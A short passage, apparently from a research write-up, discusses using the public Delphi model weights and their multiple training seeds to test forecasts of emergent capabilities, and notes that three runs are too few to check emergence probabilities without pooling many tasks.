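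The Delphi models would be a practical place to start, since their weights are public and most sizes have three seeds. Their GSM8K scores are already known, so the test would need new tasks. The models trained with 10²² operations would be better to forecast than the largest one, which has only one run. Even three runs are too few to tell a 50% chance of emergence from an 80% chance on one task, so checking the probabilities would require combining many tasks.
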